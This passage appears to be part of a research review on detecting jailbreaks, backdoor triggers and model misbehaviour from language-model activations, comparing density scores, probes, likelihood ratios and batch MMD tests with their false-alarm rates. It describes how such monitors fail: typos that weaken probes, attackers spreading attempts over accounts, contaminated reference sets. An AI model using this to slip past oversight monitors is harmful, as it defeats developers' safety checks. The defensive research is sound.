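In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fitted a density-type score to 200 ordinary instructions, with no harmful requests in the reference set. They computed a Mahalanobis distance for the change in the last token's vector from each layer to the next, then combined these distances into one score. On Llama 3 8B, the score flagged 27% of plain harmful requests and 66% of prompts with optimised suffixes, so the suffixes made a clear difference. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged 92% and 99%, so most of its apparent success against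 suffixes could have come from the harmful requests themselves.

The same detector also raised more false alarms on clean inputs than Min and colleagues intended, with average false-positive rates of 12.5% to 15.7% across four models instead of the 10% they aimed for.

A detector's measured performance also depends on how varied the harmless test prompts are. Zhong and Raghunathan retested BEAT, a backdoor detector whose developers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts. When they allowed 2% false positives on a more varied mix of conversations, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts. They note that their mix includes jailbreaks and instructional text, which are hard to separate from planted triggers.

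Their main method did much better. It records the range of values that ordinary prompts produce along the directions in which training changed the model's weights most, and flags any prompt outside that range. For 30 models with two kinds of trigger, it flagged between 0.1% and 1% of 1,000 random prompts from a chat collection not used to set the ranges. A threshold set on one collection of conversations can therefore work on another, at least for a detector that uses only a few well-chosen directions.

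### Harmless prompts that look unusual

People often mistype, and language models usually work despite the typos. In *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and measured how far the representation moved. In three families of models, the vector at the mistyped token turned by 43° to 56°, more than the difference of about 35° between two unrelated prompts, while its length stayed the same. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

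The researchers then added small typing errors to each prompt, averaging 3.3 character edits. According to a language model judge, the answers still followed the user's intent in 95% of cases and were equivalent to the original answers in 77%. A supervised probe was less robust to the errors, and its recall on malicious prompts fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts. The errors lowered the scores of malicious prompts more than they raised those of harmless ones, so the main effect was more missed attacks.

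A density score could err in the other direction, because a turn of 50° might move a harmless prompt well outside the usual region if the reference set contains only clean text. Real logs would be a better reference set in this respect, since more than 40% of user inputs contain typos, missing punctuation or odd capitals, according to measurements that Zenity Labs cites. Reading the vector later might also help. The researchers added a neutral 30-token instruction after the user's message, took the vector at the end of that instruction, and removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised the probe's recall on mistyped prompts to 98.7%, but nobody seems to have tried it with a density score.

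Typing errors can also cause failures. When every second word contained a typo, the responses to about 5% of the malicious requests in the test changed from refusal to compliance. Such a prompt could come from a careless typist or from an attacker.

Harmless questions about sensitive subjects cause a different kind of false alarm. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. When they read only the last token, they flagged 23%, 33% and 36% of the questions on three models. When Doda took the highest score at any token instead, they flagged every question. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, describe the same weakness in probes that detect weapons-related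 requests. A few high-scoring tokens can trigger an alarm when a sensitive term appears in a harmless context.

Doda got fewer false alarms by scoring the whole sequence of vectors in the user's message. The method fits one statistical model to sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones. In each model, every token's vector comes from one of two Gaussians, with learned probabilities of switching between them. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, divided by the number of tokens. The method flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. It also flagged 97% to 98% of jailbreaks, while the last-token probe flagged 64% to 87%.

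Doda's score uses densities, but it is contrastive. The table shows what each kind of detector flagged among prompts that contained no attack.

| Detector | Kind of score | Prompts without an attack | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Density | Ordinary clean inputs | 12.5–15.7% |
| Min and colleagues | Density | Plain harmful requests | 27–92% |
| Zhong and Raghunathan, activation difference | Neither density nor probe | WildChat prompts | 1.4–1.8% |
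| Zhong and Raghunathan, activation difference | Neither density nor probe | Harmful requests without the trigger | 39–85% |
| Doda, last token | Probe | XSTest questions | 23–36% |
| Doda, highest token | Probe | XSTest questions | 100% |
| Doda, whole sequence | Likelihood ratio | XSTest questions | 6–15% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the thresholds and test prompts differ. XSTest was designed to provoke false alarms, so the rates should be lower on everyday questions.

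There is less evidence on languages other than English. The clearest result comes from Feng and colleagues, whose monitor flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations until they added 20 examples. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same million chat transcripts through three models and kept the ones with the most extreme values in each direction they monitored. English accounted for 63% of these extreme transcripts in Llama, 59% in OLMo and only 43% in Qwen, with Chinese and Russian the next most common. Without each language's share of the full million, we can't tell whether other languages were over-represented. But the mix of languages among the extreme transcripts differed between models, so a developer can't assume that one model's list of problem languages applies to another.

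Dialects and code have had even less attention. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. But most of those prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the alarms could have come from the dialect, the harmful content or both. Leong also tested a mix of harmless traffic in which 74 of the 3,768 prompts were code, but gave no separate false-alarm rate for them.

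### Changes in traffic after calibration

A threshold can start producing more false positives when the mix of traffic changes, even if the detector treats each kind of prompt the same way as before. Suppose a detector flags 20% of harmless prompts that contain code and 0.6% of all other harmless prompts. If 2% of harmless prompts contain code, the overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If more programmers start using the service and that share rises to 20%, the false-positive rate rises to about 4.5%.

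Leong measured a similar effect in a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's scores. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap between the distribution of the latest scores and a stored reference distribution is too wide. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one. The sources included assistant chats, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Recalibrating on representative traffic would remedy this.

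These false alarms each concern a stream of prompts, so their rates aren't comparable with the share of single prompts that a density detector flags. Leong also assembled the mix from public datasets and did not follow one service over time. A similar study of representation likelihood would fit the density to one month's logs and test it on logs from the following months.

Regularly updating the reference set would keep up with such changes, but each update could also let attacks into the set. When the model is updated, the developer has to run the reference prompts through the new model and fit the density again, because the old mean and covariance describe the old model's vectors.

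### Why rare attacks affect the two tasks differently

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are adversarial, 5,000 are natural failures and 994,000 are neither. A detector flags 81.1% of the adversarial prompts, which is the recall Derya and Sunar measured on optimised prompts. It also flags 1% of each of the other two groups. The last column assumes instead that 20% of the natural failures look unusual enough to be flagged.

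| | Prompts | Flagged | Flagged if 20% of natural failures look unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 1,000 | 811 | 811 |
| Natural failures | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Neither | 994,000 | 9,940 | 9,940 |
| All flags | 1,000,000 | 10,801 | 11,751 |
| Adversarial share of all flags | | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial share of flagged failures | | 94% | 45% |

In both cases, more than nine in ten of the detector's flags are false, so it is poor at spotting attacks among all prompts. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. At a false-positive rate of 15%, close to what Min and colleagues measured, the detector would raise about 150,000 false alarms, and about 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

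If 1% of the harmless prompts were in one unfamiliar language that the detector flags 98% of the time, as in the Swahili test, the adversarial share of all flags would fall from 7.5% to about 4%.

Harmless prompts don't affect the sorting of known failures, because the developer has already excluded them. If the detector flags 1% of natural failures, 94% of the failures it flags are attacks. But this result depends almost entirely on how natural failures score. If the detector flags 20% of them, more than half of the flagged failures are natural. The same change hardly affects spotting, where the adversarial share of flagged prompts falls only from 7.5% to 6.9%.

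A developer who wants to study natural failures would keep the unflagged ones. In the first case, 4,950 of the 5,139 unflagged failures (96%) are natural, compared with 83% before filtering. In the second case, the share is still about 95%, but the filter has removed a fifth of the natural failures, the ones with the most unusual representations. If Open Philanthropy is right that rare, egregious behaviour tends to come with unusual activations, the filter would discard the natural failures that Open Philanthropy most wanted to find.

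Both sorting results assume that someone has already found all 6,000 failures by other means.

### Testing prompts in batches

If single prompts give too weak a signal, a developer can use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of new prompts and a batch of ordinary ones could have come from the same distribution. Many slightly unusual prompts can together produce a clear difference, even if none would be flagged alone.

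Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used such a test to detect people who query a model thousands of times to train a copy of it. Most of these queries look like normal requests, so they are a useful test of the method. They aren't adversarial prompts in the sense used here, because they don't make the model fail. Scoring the queries one at a time by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.70.

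The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a batch *X* of new prompts and a batch *Y* of ordinary ones,

MMD² = average similarity within *X* + average similarity within *Y* − 2 × average similarity between *X* and *Y*

where the similarity of two prompts falls from 1 towards 0 as their vectors move apart. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each batch and also 0.5 between them, the result is 0. If the similarity between them is only 0.4, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The threshold comes from comparing ordinary batches with each other, so it requires no examples of attacks. The vectors came from a separate text-embedding model, so the test measures the texts and not the internal state of the model under attack.

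The test raised a false alarm on 0.3% of ordinary batches of 1,500 queries. Its recall depended on the share of attack queries in the batch.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary batches | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, adapted to batches | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis score caught more of the batches with 5% attack queries, but it flagged one ordinary batch in seven. Most of the ordinary queries came from standard language datasets, such as film reviews and encyclopaedia questions. Only one of the four attack scenarios used real chats, and those covered only medical topics. False alarms could be more common in a general chatbot's more varied traffic.

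Any test of this kind weakens when attacks make up a small share of the batch. MMD² is the squared distance between the two batches' averages, after a transformation of the vectors. If a fraction ρ of a batch consists of attacks, the average moves ρ times as far as it would in a batch of only attacks, so MMD² is ρ² times as large. At 5%, it is 1/400 as large. Random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to batch size, so halving the share of attacks requires batches about four times as large to detect them as reliably. In Liu, Guo and Dong's tests on five of the datasets, when 5% of queries were attacks, recall was 74% with batches of 1,500 but only 1% with batches of 100.

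In the example above, attacks make up 0.1% of the traffic, a fiftieth of that 5%. By the same rule, the test would need batches about 2,500 times as large, or nearly four million prompts. Batches drawn from all traffic would therefore miss such attacks, but testing one account at a time could work much better, because someone who tries hundreds of variations of a jailbreak fills most of their own batch with attacks. The MMD test detected nearly all batches in which at least half the queries were attacks, even with only 100 queries per batch. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

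The test also depends on a reference set free of attacks. When 1% of the reference queries were attacks, recall on batches with 5% attack queries fell from 60% to 31%. When 5% of the reference queries were attacks, recall fell to 0.3%, and the test flagged 63% of the clean batches because it had been calibrated to treat a 5% share of attacks as normal. A developer who updates the reference set from unfiltered logs could gradually contaminate it in this way.

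*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a two-sample test to a language model's hidden states, which brings the method closer to representation likelihood. The test also requires only an attack-free reference set. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features that differ between the batches, which could help a developer find the prompts responsible. These features divided the jailbreaks into those with elaborate framing and those with direct requests. Harmless prompts showed the same division, so neither feature marks a prompt as an attack.

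A batch alarm indicates that traffic has changed, but the cause may be innocent. When the seahorse question spread in September 2025, a batch test might well have flagged thousands of nearly identical prompts, many of them from people who were merely curious. A batch test also cannot sort known failures one by one. It could compare a month's failures as a group with failures already known to be natural, but nobody appears to have tried this.

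### What laboratories report using

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently described very similar systems for production use. A lightweight probe screens all traffic, and a language model that takes more compute checks only what the probe flags. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed.

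A second check makes a high rate of false flags much easier to tolerate. In the example, the language model would check only the 10,801 flagged prompts, about 1% of the traffic. If it confirmed 90% of the real attacks among them and wrongly confirmed 1% of the other prompts, about 730 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain, so 88% of the final flags would be correct. A density score could be the first stage in the same way, as long as the second check doesn't make the same mistakes.

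Anthropic has also put more effort into reading activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced one such method in May, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team says it aims to catch and explain model misbehaviour, which is a different problem from deciding whether somebody built a prompt to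 cause it.

No laboratory appears to have published anything about using density scoring on representations in production. This is only weak evidence that none does, since companies have reason to hide the details of their defences from attackers.
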